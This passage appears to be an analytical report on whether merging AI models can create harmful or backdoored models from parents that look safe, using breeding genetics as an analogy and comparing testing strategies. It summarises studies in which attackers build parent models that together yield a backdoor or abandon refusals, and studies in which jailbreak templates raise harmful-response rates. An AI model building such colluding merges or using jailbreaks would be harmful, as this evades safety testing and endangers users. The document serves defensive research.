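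Even a complete pedigree cannot be used to warn people until someone has found a harmful model. If that model is a merge, the pedigree lists its parents but does not show whether the harm came from one of them or from combining them. Warning people about every relative could then lead them to discard many sound models, much as American beef breeders once gave up whole lines to get rid of dwarfism.

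### Test combinations

People who want to test combinations think safety may be a property of the combination, in which case examining the parts can't settle it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for AI agents. Suppose a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and one agent has the first while another has the second. Neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. The paper concludes that developers who check components separately and then combine them have no formal guarantee that the whole is safe.

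The proof has the same structure as a complementary defect, but it shows only that such cases are possible, not how often they occur. It also concerns agents that pool intact capabilities, whereas Khan and colleagues found that a merge can lose much of what its parents could do. A merged model might therefore lose one of the two "keys" needed for the harm.

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI agents, cites work on features that work properly alone but clash when combined. Engineers look for such clashes with combinatorial testing, in which they test a limited set of configurations chosen so that, for example, every pair of settings occurs together at least once.

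For merged models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) support this view most clearly. In *From Purity to Peril*, they deliberately built parent models that looked harmless but produced a backdoored model when merged. This result is the strongest reason not to stop at testing the parents. They call for security audits throughout the merging pipeline, which is broader than testing combinations because it would also cover the parents and the finished model.

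It is less clear who should make the trial merges. An uploader doesn't know which partners other people will choose. Someone merging models does, but only for one merge at a time, and a platform would have to pay for tests of merges that nobody may ever make. The developer of the base model could make some trial merges before release. Casper and colleagues list merging among the modifications that can weaken a model's safety and say that worst-case tests need to cover the full range of modifications. Such tests are rare. Of the ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 whose documentation they reviewed, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published results for deliberately altered versions, and those were altered by fine-tuning.

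A trial merge also covers only the partner, merging method and mixing weights that the tester chose. A tester who picks the wrong mixing weight could miss a harmful merge, just as growing the thale cress hybrids in warm conditions would have hidden their disease.

### Test the finished merge

The simplest proposal is to test the merged model that people will use. If it gives harmful answers, it is unsafe whatever the cause, so the tester doesn't need to know which models were merged or how they pass on their traits. The tester also doesn't have to test merges that nobody wants.

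People already do something close to this. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, publishers and users who suspected a flaw in a parent model relied more on testing their own models' behavior than on tracing which models were related. Whoever merges the models would normally run the tests before publishing, and a careful deployer would repeat them for the intended use.

Whether a merge appears safe depends heavily on the test. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three base models and gave each one 400 harmful requests in fixed wording. Merges that added a mathematics skill to Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B appeared safe. The researchers then tried six publicly known jailbreak templates, which phrase requests to get round a model's refusals. The harmful-response rate was 66% to 76% for the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% for the Llama merges.

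The weakness may have existed before merging. In a separate test that automatically searched for wording that would defeat the refusals, the rate for the unmerged Qwen model rose from 24% to 48%. A tester who looks only at the merged model might therefore blame merging for a fault in the base model. Ma and colleagues also found that the four merging methods they tried gave average harmful-response rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other. If this holds more widely, testers may not need to repeat every test for every method.

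Harm that neither parent shows is harder to test for, because examining the parents doesn't reveal what to look for. Song and Zheng write that methods for evaluating abilities found in a merged model but in none of its parents "remain poorly developed". A backdoor is even harder to test for, since the tester would have to guess the trigger.

Testing only at the end can also be too late. Once someone publishes a merged model, others can merge it again. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had on average 30% more influence than comparable unmerged ones, measured by downloads of their descendants. If the model fails the test, its publisher can withdraw it, but the parents stay online. Unless someone finds out which parent contributed to the harm, other people can repeat the mistake with them.

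### Where the views part

**Does the genetics apply?** Breeders can plan matings because genes follow known rules. If harm in merges behaved like a recessive defect, merging close relatives would be risky, and developers could use a pedigree to see which merges to avoid. If it behaved like a complementary defect, a few well-chosen testers could reveal carriers, as they do in wheat. If it followed no pattern, breeders' rules would not help developers choose trial merges, and the case for testing each finished merge would be much stronger.

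**Do safe parents produce harmful merges?** Wang and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately arrange for safe parent models to produce a harmful merge, but left open whether this happens by accident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes a contrary claim about one simple kind of merge, between a base model and its instruct version, which its developer has trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful requests. It calls the base model the "Safety Floor" and argues that the merge is at least as safe as the base. Across mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the Qwen model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62%. Scores on a test of toxic text worsened to about the base model's level.

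The argument is that merging adds no new danger when the base model is already public. That doesn't help a deployer who expected the merged model to be as safe as the instruct version. The argument also covers only merges of a base model with one of its descendants. Merging two fine-tuned models adds two different task vectors, which these measurements don't cover. Ma and colleagues offer limited evidence from ordinary merges. Adding a mathematics skill to Mistral-7B raised its harmful-response rate, although the base model's rate was already 48%.

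**Can anyone recognise a carrier?** If so, checking models individually would take far less work than any other solution. Wang and colleagues report that even the best-informed detectors they tried missed their parent models. Ma and colleagues had more success with an easier problem. They measured how much a task vector overlaps with the part of the weights associated with refusing harmful requests, and could distinguish vectors that remove refusals from vectors for ordinary skills without running the merged model. But they had located that part of the weights using a model altered by the same method, and a carrier of an unknown defect might show no such overlap. They recommend using the measure to decide which merges to test first.

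The users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues would make it compulsory to disclose a model's ancestry. Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", and that new rules would not help with the millions of models already online. They would rather infer the family tree from the models' weights. Casper and colleagues warn that existing methods mostly assume that a model has only one parent, so they could fail on merges in particular.

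**Are trial merges practical?** Making a merge takes little computation, but testing it properly takes much more work. Ma and colleagues had to score 48,000 answers from the fixed requests alone, each with two automated judges, for only three base models and two added skills. They ran the more demanding search for weaknesses on a selection of the merges, with 50 requests each. Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month when Horwitz and colleagues wrote. Trial merges at that scale would be realistic only if merging with a few standard partners could reveal most carriers, or if testers could tell in advance which combinations were worth testing.

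## How far the genetics carries over to merged weights

Breeders' methods can help with models only if merging, like crossing, can produce a trait that neither parent shows. Whether it can depends on how harm varies with the weights.

Suppose harm is linear, so that each change to a weight adds or removes a fixed amount of harm regardless of the other weights. Averaging the parents' weights then averages their harm. Parents that score 0.1 and 0.3 produce a merge that scores 0.2, and no average can be worse than its worse parent. If the user instead adds both parents' full task vectors to a harmless base model, the merge scores 0.4. That is worse than either parent, but anyone who had tested the parents could have predicted it, and two harmless parents would still produce a harmless merge.

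### How an average can be worse than both parents

The conclusion changes if the effect of one weight depends on another. Suppose, for illustration, that harm equals 4ab, where a and b are the changes that training made to two weights. This formula is invented, and real harm will not follow it exactly.

| Model | a | b | Harm (4ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second parent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
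| Average of the two parents | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| That merge averaged with a clean model | ¼ | ¼ | 0.25 |
| That merge averaged with the first parent | ¾ | ¼ | 0.75 |

Both parents are harmless because each has only one of the two changes. Averaging them keeps half of each change and gives a harm score of 1, while adding the full task vectors would give 4. Merging the harmful model with a clean one halves both changes, which cuts the harm to a quarter.

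Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give the general rule. For any score, and with each change at the strength it has in the merge,

effect of both changes = effect of the first alone + effect of the second alone + interaction

This is exact because the interaction is defined as whatever the two separate effects don't explain. Testing the parents gives information about the separate effects but not about the interaction. In the example, both separate effects are 0 and the interaction is 1.

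Ji and colleagues also show that, for a smooth score, the interaction is at most K × (size of the first change) × (size of the second change), where K limits how sharply the score can curve. In the example, K is 4 and each change has size ½, so the limit is 1, which the merge reaches. Small changes can therefore produce only a small interaction unless K is large. They did not establish a value of K for the language models they tested. A model may also switch abruptly between refusing a request and answering it, which a smooth score does not capture.

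Two changes can interact even when their task vectors are at right angles, as they are in the example. A tester therefore cannot use the angle between task vectors to decide which pairs to skip, a check that would otherwise have ruled out most of them.

Biologists call a hybrid transgressive when one of its traits lies outside the range of its parents. Fish jaws are an example that is close to averaging. Holzman and Hulsey (2017), in *Mechanical Transgressive Segregation and the Rapid Origin of Trophic Novelty*, measured the jaws of 35 cichlid species from Lake Malawi and simulated crosses between them. Each bone and muscle in a hybrid's jaw can be within the parents' range while the jaw's performance is outside it, because performance depends on how the parts combine. As a simplified example, if bite force were muscle strength times leverage, parents with 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 would both bite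 with force 2, but a hybrid with 1.5 of each would bite with force 2.25. In the simulations, an average of 12% of hybrids fell outside the parents' range for jaw-closing force and 34% for how far the upper jaw moves. This happened more often when the parents performed alike, since a narrow range is easier to leave, and two models that both pass a safety test are alike in this sense.

Some harmful interactions appear only when more than two parents are merged. If harm were 27abc and each of three parents had one of the changes, merging any two would be harmless, but averaging all three would give a harm score of 1. Ji and colleagues warn that updates compatible in pairs may not be compatible as a group. Such cases seem to be the norm in yeast. The review *Evolution and molecular bases of reproductive isolation* describes a 2015 study of crosses between yeast strains in which 103 of 117 harmful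 interactions involved more than two genes. If models behave similarly, testing only two-parent merges would miss most harmful combinations.

### Interactions in real networks

In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) provide evidence that interactions in trained networks are strong. They fine-tuned copies of an image classifier on six tasks. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of tasks, they added a fifth of one task's vector to the model trained on the other and recorded how its outputs changed. They also made two forecasts of each change, one by measuring the vector's effect at the fine-tuned model receiving it and the other by measuring its effect at the shared base model. The two forecasts would be identical if a task vector's effect did not depend on the other weights.

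Forecasts made at the receiving model matched the direction of the real change much more closely than those made at the base model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, they averaged 0.949 at the receiving model and 0.122 at the base. The difference appeared within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the weights had moved only about a fifth of their eventual distance. In small trials with language models, forecasts scored between 0.77 and 0.98 at the receiving model and between 0.11 and 0.68 at the base.

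A tester who finds an adapter harmless when attached to the base model may therefore know little about what it will do when merged with another fine-tuned model. But an interaction can be strong without being dangerous. The additions in the main experiment changed the classifier's chosen answer in only 1% of cases, and Hidekel and Raviv measured accuracy, not safety.

A merge can also perform worse than expected without any interaction. Ji and colleagues describe two specialists, each of which improves its own task by 1 point and damages the other's by 2. Their average is half a point worse than the base model on both tasks. A tester could predict this loss by testing both specialists on both tasks, but not by testing each only on its own. Before blaming a harmful merge on a complementary defect, a tester should check that both parents passed the test that the merge failed.

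Such damage was common in their experiments, which used randomly altered copies of language models instead of fine-tuned ones. They picked the best copy for each of two tasks and averaged the two copies. Across 525 trials on five models, 57.9% of these averages were worse than the base model on at least one task.

### Recombination and TIES

In genetics, an offspring can exceed both parents even when every gene has a fixed effect. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* (Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick, 2012) describes the two-gene case. One parent is AAbb and the other aaBB, and each capital letter adds the same amount to a trait. Both parents have two capitals, and so do their offspring, which are AaBb. When these offspring breed with each other, their genes reshuffle, and some grandchildren are AABB, with four capitals, or aabb, with none.

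Plain averaging stops at the first-generation stage because it takes half of each parent at every position. If harm is linear, the parents' scores therefore predict the average's score. TIES drops opposing changes instead of averaging them, so it can combine whole changes from different parents. In another invented example, suppose that harm is a + b, that one parent's changes are +1 and −0.9, and that the other's are −0.9 and +1. Each parent scores 0.1, and so does their average. If trimming does not remove the +1 at either position, TIES keeps both, and the merge scores 2. The parents' scores are therefore enough to predict linear harm for averages and weighted sums, but not for every popular merging method.

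### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a cow, which has two copies of most genes, a model has only one value for each weight, so no sound copy can mask a faulty one. The closest equivalent to a recessive defect would be a change that is harmful only above a certain strength and that both parents have at a safe strength. Adding the two task vectors in full would double the change and could push it past the safe limit, while averaging them would keep it at the parents' strength.

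The parents of a calf contribute half of its genes each, while a user can mix models in any proportion. With mixing weights that add up to 1, harm in the 4ab example is four times the product of the two:

| Mixing weights | Harm of the merge |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 |

A merge can also have more than two parents. Averaging the two carriers equally with two clean models reduces the harm to 0.25.

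Genes also segregate: because chance decides which variant a parent passes on, full siblings differ and a defect can skip a generation. *Gene duplicates cause hybrid lethality between sympatric species of Mimulus*, a study of monkeyflowers, describes a lethal defect that never appeared in the parent lines or in the first cross between them. When the hybrids reproduced, about 1 in 16 of their seedlings had no chlorophyll. Nothing like this happens when people average models. The same parents, method and mixing weights give the same merge every time, and averaging two identical siblings returns the same model again. (DARE is an exception, since it deletes changes at random.)

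This makes testing a model easier than testing a bull in one way. Breeders need many healthy calves to show that a bull doesn't carry a harmful gene, but repeating the same trial merge adds no information. In this respect models are more like purebred wheat, where one cross with the right tester is enough to reveal a gene for hybrid necrosis. The uncertainty comes instead from the choice of partner, method and mixing weights, and from whether the test prompts would reveal the harm.

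Harmful variants in cattle and wheat arose by accident, and breeders can estimate how common they are. But an attacker can design two models to be harmless apart and harmful together, as Wang and colleagues did. The attacker can also choose popular models as partners and test the parents against known detectors before publishing them. No natural frequency would help estimate how often such attacks happen.

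### Close and distant relatives

Recessive and complementary defects call for opposite advice about whether to cross relatives. Inbreeding brings out recessive defects. *Domestication reshaped the genetic basis of inbreeding depression in a maize landrace* mentions that Darwin's self-fertilised maize plants were on average 17% shorter than outcrossed ones. Crossing with an unrelated line usually hides the faulty variants again.

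With complementary defects, the risk comes from crossing separate lines. The harm in the 4ab example arises the same way, so complementary defects are the closer match for merging. A user who followed the cattle breeder's rule and avoided merging close relatives would exclude the pairs least likely to produce a new combination.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare merging with inbreeding in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*. They measure the kinship of two models by the correlation between their task vectors, which is near 1 if training changed both models in the same way and near 0 if the changes are unrelated. Starting with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, they repeatedly merged the best-scoring models. The best average score on three tests reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped improving. By then, most of the models they were merging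 had a kinship above 0.9. In a second run, they also merged the best model in each generation with the candidate least related to it, and the score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

They liken the stall to inbreeding depression, while noting that genes and weights operate differently. The comparison is loose. *The evolutionary ecology of inbreeding depression in wild plant populations* defines inbreeding depression as a loss of fitness in inbred offspring compared with outbred ones, but the merged models mostly levelled off, with the best of the next two generations scoring 68.59 and 68.53. The cause also differs, because inbred animals suffer when they inherit faulty variants from both parents, whereas averaging two nearly identical models gives nearly the same model.

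In Hu and colleagues' data on public merges, the more closely related two models were, the less the merge's score differed from its parents' average, with a correlation of −0.59. One merge of models with a kinship of 0.02 scored 2.89 points above its parents' average, while another with a kinship of 0.99 scored 0.11 above. Kinship predicted the size of the difference better than its direction. If harm follows the same pattern, testers should start with merges of distantly related models. But Hu and colleagues did not measure harm, and a merge could have a new fault on a few requests without a visible change in its average score.

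### What happens over several generations

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging with breeding in much more detail. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, starts from an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised to Darwin in 1867. Many people then thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. Jenkin argued that if this were true, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross and soon disappear. Mendel's discovery that genes pass on whole removed the objection, but Gilestro argues that the objection does apply to averaged models. If one of N parents has a useful change, their average has it at only 1/N of its strength.

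A carrier bull's descendants inherit either the whole faulty variant or none of it. A model that descends from a carrier through n equal merges with clean models always has the harmful change, but at (1/2)ⁿ of its original strength. In the 4ab example, the harm falls from 1 to 0.5 if a carrier goes through one such merge before it is merged with the model carrying the other change, and to 0.03 if it goes through five. Distant ancestors would therefore matter much less in models than in cattle, where Ivanhoe's variant was still fully lethal when it surfaced decades later.

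Real merges only roughly follow this rule. Gilestro notes that networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs. In tests by Khan and colleagues, most skills survived an equal merge better than the rule predicts. A user who adds full task vectors does not dilute anything. In Gilestro's tests on hard tasks, the average of three 7-billion-weight specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, the merged model scored 0.87 and the best specialist scored 0.81.

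Gilestro then studied merging over six generations, using three lines of models that started from one base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every line learned one new skill from 300 examples, reviewed its earlier skills with 150 more, and passed its adapter to the next generation. Each line learned the six skills, such as answering science questions or finding an answer in a text, in a different order. The lines followed different merging rules, and Gilestro ran each rule three times.

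| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the first two generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current model from another line | 0.27 |

The lines that always merged with each other kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations and then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. A developer who tested only the early merges would have had no warning. Lines that could refuse a merge did so 44% of the time at first and every time by the sixth generation, which prevented the collapse. Stopping merges on a fixed schedule worked just as well.

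The cause of the collapse is only partly clear. Two of the skills required answers in conflicting formats, "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other, and a merged model cannot follow both. Gilestro expected this conflict to determine when the collapse came, and tested this by moving the two skills to the first two generations or the last two. The timing hardly changed, and when the conflicting skills came last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before they were introduced. The cause seems to be something that grows with each generation, either the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, but the experiment could not separate the two.

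The experiment shows that merging can do cumulative damage to a model's abilities that early tests miss. A model that gets three-quarters of its answers wrong has lost ability, but it has not gained a harmful trait. Gilestro did not test whether any of the models answered harmful requests, so the results are not evidence that safe models become dangerous over the generations.

Gilestro also lists which parts of the comparison have support. The ones that bear on merging are:

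| In breeding | In merging | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing unites useful variants from different parents | A merge of specialists outperforms each of them | Measured in language models |
| Offspring fail when their parents' variants are incompatible | A merge fails when its parents learned conflicting answers | Measured, with conflicts that Gilestro trained in on purpose |
| Separated lines become incompatible by accident | Models trained apart become incompatible without any conflict | Looked for, not found |
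| Plants breed with seed stored from an earlier generation | A model merges with its own ancestor | Measured in language models |
| A cross breaks up combinations of genes that work together | A merge damages skills that depend on one another | Simulated, untested in language models |
| The choice of mates shapes a population | The choice of merging partners shapes a family of models | Simulated, untested in language models |

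(In another experiment, parents that disagreed more often on the same questions tended to produce worse merges.)

The accidental incompatibility in the third row is the true counterpart of the thale cress disease. To look for it, Gilestro separately trained pairs of small image classifiers for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. The two models in each pair were trained on classes that didn't overlap, and nothing in their training conflicted. No incompatibility appeared. Language models trained on separate skills for up to 12 rounds merged better the longer they had trained.

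Merging the classifiers did produce a trait that neither parent had, but a useful one. Each parent had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 on the full set, while the model made by averaging their weights scored 0.955. A merge might combine a dangerous ability split between two models in the same way. With the classifiers, though, each half of the ability was visible in one of the parents, so a tester would have known what to look for.

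## Whether two safe parents can produce a harmful merge

Most of the evidence on harmful merges concerns cases where at least one parent was already unsafe. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare this to mixing beer with sewage. They ask whether merging two safe models can also produce a harmful one, much as Mentos and Coke are harmless separately but react violently when combined.

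### When one parent is already unsafe

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, gave 1,733 unsafe prompts to merged models and their parents. They merged general chat models, which usually refuse such prompts, with specialists in science, mathematics or medicine, which refuse less often. A program searched for the best mixing weights by trying out candidate merges on example questions. In one version, the examples tested only specialist knowledge. In the other, they also included harmful questions, paired with refusals from the parents. With TIES as the merging method, the harmful-response rates were:

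| Parents | Merge tuned for knowledge only | Merge tuned for knowledge and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (8.5%) and MAmmoTH2 (35.2%) | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 (2.1%) and OpenBioLLM (51.7%) | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| Mistral (8.4%), WizardMath (20.0%) and MAmmoTH2 (35.0%) | 50.9% | 23.4% |

Including the refusals reduced the rate by 16 to 28 points, and accuracy on ordinary test questions rose slightly. The search changed only the mixing weights and other merging settings, so it could preserve a parent's existing refusals but not create new ones. Hammoud and colleagues therefore assume that at least one parent is reasonably safe.

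Two of the merges tuned only for knowledge were more harmful than any of their parents. One of these, the three-way merge, scored 16 points worse than its most harmful parent. An unsafe parent's score is therefore not an upper limit on how harmful the merge can be.

Wang and colleagues cite *BadMerging*, a 2024 attack on image models, as another case of harm that comes from one parent, in which a backdoored parent passes its backdoor to the merged model.

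A parent can also become unsafe without anyone intending it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama-2 Chat to understand images after filtering unsafe text and images out of the training data. The model's harmful-response rate on written requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Anyone choosing parents for a merge therefore has to measure their safety rather than infer it from harmless training data. Lee and colleagues recommend merging as a remedy, because combining such a model with a safety-tuned one restored much of its safety with little loss of usefulness.

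### Harmful merges built on purpose

Wang and colleagues found that two safe parents can produce a merged model with a working backdoor. The parent models gave the attacker's chosen answer to inputs containing the backdoor's trigger no more often than random guessing would, but the merged model gave it nearly 100% of the time. The result held across 12 datasets for image classifiers, text classifiers and two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. It also held for four merging methods and for merges of more than two models.

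The harm in these experiments was narrow. The datasets covered tasks such as recognising traffic signs and sorting film reviews, so the backdoor produced a wrong label when the trigger appeared. The results prove that two parents can pass a test that their merge fails, but they don't show that a merged chatbot would start answering harmful requests in general.

Later work showed that two safe parents can produce a harmful merge. In *Colluding LoRA* (2026), two adapters for Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 0% of the requests in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, but together they complied with 91% or 100%, depending on which automated judge rated the answers.

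Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered whole models instead of adapters. They took two fine-tuned models from each of three families, altered both, and merged them. The table gives harmful-response rates on AdvBench's 520 requests before and after the alterations:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
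| Other parent | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| Their merge | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |

The merges of altered parents are close to worst cases, because Li and colleagues searched for the merging settings that gave the highest harm. The mixing weights made a large difference to the Mistral merge, which scored 84.8% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but 46.9% with 0.9 and 0.1. This roughly fits the 4ab example, in which harm is greatest when the parents contribute equally. The Llama 3 merge scored only 14.2% when DARE deleted 80% of the changes, but the Mistral merge stayed above 63% however many were deleted, so no single merging method can be relied on to remove the harm.

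### How safe the altered parents were

Li and colleagues write that the altered parents kept "safety scores comparable to unmodified versions". This is true of both Mistral parents and one of the Llama 3 parents, but the harmful-response rates of the other three rose by more than 20 percentage points. The other Llama 3 parent went from answering about 5 of the 520 requests to about 121.

In every pair, at least one altered parent answered more than 20% of the harmful requests, so a platform with that limit would have rejected all three pairs. It would also have rejected the original Mistral models. A platform that instead compared each model with its original would have noticed the problem in both Llama families but probably not in Mistral.

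The parents also lost knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, all six scored 5 to 16 points lower than before. The Mistral parents, whose safety had changed least, lost the most, falling from 64.1% each to 48.1% and 49.7%. Anyone who tested them against the originals would have seen that something was wrong. But an attacker can upload an altered model under a new name, and then a tester may have no original to compare it with and no reason to read a mediocre score as a sign of sabotage.

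The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about safe parents than the paper's title suggests. It is still good evidence that merging can produce far more harm than either parent does alone. Adding the two parents' rates together gives 55%, 26% and 49%, well below what Li and colleagues measured for the merges. *Colluding LoRA* is the better example of parents that looked safe, since its adapters often scored zero when tested alone.

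Li and colleagues also merged their altered models using the method of Hammoud and colleagues, which includes refusals in the search for mixing weights. The search gave almost all the weight to one parent, so the result was hardly a merge. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence because the user wanted a balanced merge. A careful user could also take such a lopsided result as a warning to examine the combination more closely, even if each model seems acceptable on its own.

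### Whether it happens by accident

There seems to be no documented case of two safe parents producing a harmful merge by accident. Such a case would need two models, neither designed to cause harm, that both passed a safety test and whose merge clearly failed the same test.

Li and colleagues write in their introduction that merged models can answer harmful requests that both parents would reject. They cite only Hammoud and colleagues for the claim that ordinary merging can damage safety. But every merge in that study had a parent with a harmful-response rate of at least 35%, so the study can't show what happens when all the parents are safe.

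The paper's control merges suggest that merging alone adds little harm. Before the alterations, the three merges scored 1.9%, 3.1% and 24.0%, close to their parents' scores. The Llama 3 merge was slightly worse than both of its parents, but it differed from the worse one by only about 6 answers out of 520.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a larger set of control merges. Its researchers fine-tuned six chat models separately on each of five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then merged every pair of fine-tuned models that came from the same chat model, making ten merges per chat model and 60 in all. When they sent the merges harmful requests in plain wording, the average harmful-response rate was at or near zero for all six chat models.

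These merges were an easy case. The parents had trained on their data only once, at a low learning rate, so they had probably not moved far from the shared starting model, which makes a harmful interaction unlikely. They also still refused harmful requests, unlike the image-trained model that Lee and colleagues studied.

### Ordinary merges that were worse than both parents

The closest thing to an accidental case comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*. They merged publicly available models with standard methods, as a baseline for a safer method of their own, and tested the results on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The rates for their two-parent merges were:

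| Parents | Merge by adding scaled task vectors | Merge by TIES |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM (28.25%) and a Llama 2 coding model (15.5%) | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct (54.75%) and MetaMath (46.0%) | 55.75% | 62.0% |
| WizardLM (28.25%) and WizardMath (45.75%) | 31.75% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (21.5%) and MAmmoTH2 (42.0%) | 26.5% | 35.75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (21.5%) and a Llama 3 coding model (61.25%) | 38.0% | 45.0% |

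In the first two rows, both merges were worse than either parent. The WizardLM merge with the coding model is more interesting because its parents were the safest pair in the table, yet the merge exceeded the worse parent by almost 9 points. SORRY-Bench, a second test, showed the same pattern: the parents scored 32% and 12%, and the merges scored 36% and 44%. Nobody had designed these models to be harmful together, but neither parent was safe to begin with, so merging moderately worsened an existing problem.

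Ma, Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicts between the parents' changes, because many of the parts of the models that matter most for refusing harmful requests also matter for mathematics or programming. Their method, which tries to keep the parents' important changes separate, brought the merge of WizardLM and the coding model down to 14.75%, slightly below the safer parent. The harmfulness of the merge therefore depended on the merging method as well as the parents.

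Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a model has to be both willing and able to answer a harmful request. One parent might have a low score because it often refuses, and the other because it often gives useless answers. A merge with the first parent's ability and the second's willingness would be more harmful than both. This would be a complementary defect made from two ordinary traits. The programming scores are consistent with this explanation, since the two merges solved 31% and 29% of the problems on one coding test, compared with 26% and 23% for the parents. But programming skill is only a rough sign of how well a model could answer harmful requests.

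If this explanation is right, testers should be suspicious of a weak model with a low harmful-response rate. Ma, Liu and colleagues make a similar point about one of their failed merges, which looked safe only because it could no longer follow instructions. A parent this weak would pass a test that counts harmful answers, even if it had no tendency to refuse.

### Ordinary merges that lost a safety skill

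Merging can also remove a protection without adding any harmful ability. Ma and colleagues, who benchmarked merges with added skills, call safety "the property most easily lost" in merging. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example in which both parents had been trained for safety.

They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One learned to grade how harmful a medical request was on a four-step scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreak attempts. They merged the two in equal parts by four methods:

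| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreak attempts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Parent trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| SLERP (a curved form of averaging) | 12.9% | 81.2% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% |
| DARE combined with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% |

The merges still refused most attacks, but they were worse at assigning requests one of four harm grades than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time. They would have been useless for sorting requests by risk.

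The task vectors were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.011, so they did not pull in opposite directions. They differed mainly in size. The parent trained to refuse had about 29 times as many training examples, and its changes in each layer were four to five times as large.

Choudhary and colleagues then retrained one parent on as many examples as the other. With three of the four methods, the merges still graded no more than 10.5% of requests correctly. The merge that combined DARE and TIES graded 20.0% correctly, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreak attempts, about the same as the unmodified model. This merge had lost most of what both parents had learned about safety. The size of the changes seems to matter, but using equal amounts of training data did not solve the problem.

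This is an accidental loss of safety, but not a harmful trait that both parents lacked. The unmodified model already let most jailbreak attempts through, and the grading parent refused almost none of them. The experiment covers only one pair of small models, but it does show that testers have to check each safety skill separately, because a good refusal score can hide the loss of another skill.

Merged adapters can lose ordinary abilities in the same way. In tests by Aharon and colleagues, a simple merge of four public adapters that had passed their checks lost 18.3 points on a programming test. When they halved the strength of each adapter's changes, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

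### How much the missing cases prove

No accident has been documented, which would be more reassuring if researchers had looked harder for one. The 60 merges in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* are among the most relevant, because their parents were safe and nobody had tampered with them. If 2% of such merges were harmful, the share of sick hybrids that Bomblies and colleagues found in thale cress, the chance of seeing no harmful merge among 60 independent ones would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Finding none would only make rates above about 5% unlikely. These merges provide even weaker evidence because they were not independent, since the same five datasets produced all the parents.

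Even if only 1% of merges of safe parents were harmful, a platform with 10,000 such merges would have 100 harmful ones. Nobody has measured the rate, and it could be far lower. Merges designed to be harmful don't help to estimate it, because their designers selected the rare combinations of weights that would cause harm.

Average scores can also hide harmful behavior that a merge produces by accident. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unaltered Mistral parents answered 25.0% and 21.9% of the harmful requests, and their merge answered 24.0%. These figures would be the same whether the merge answered requests that its parents also answered or requests that both had refused. A researcher would have to compare the models' responses to each request to find out which happened.

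A better study would take many ordinary public merges with known parents, give the same requests to each merge and all its parents, and count the requests that only the merge answers harmfully. It would need to repeat each request, since a model can refuse once and answer the next time, and to include jailbreaks and merges of distantly related models.

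## Whether a carrier can be recognised before merging

Merging and testing every pair of models would be impractical, so it would help to know from the parents alone which pairs are risky. Cattle breeders can do this with a DNA test once they know the faulty gene. Researchers have looked for a similar test for models, a way to predict from measurements of two parents how their merge will turn out. Nearly all of this work is about predicting a loss of ability, such as solving fewer mathematics problems. Carriers are a different problem, because their merge gains a harmful trait that neither parent shows.

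### Measuring an interaction

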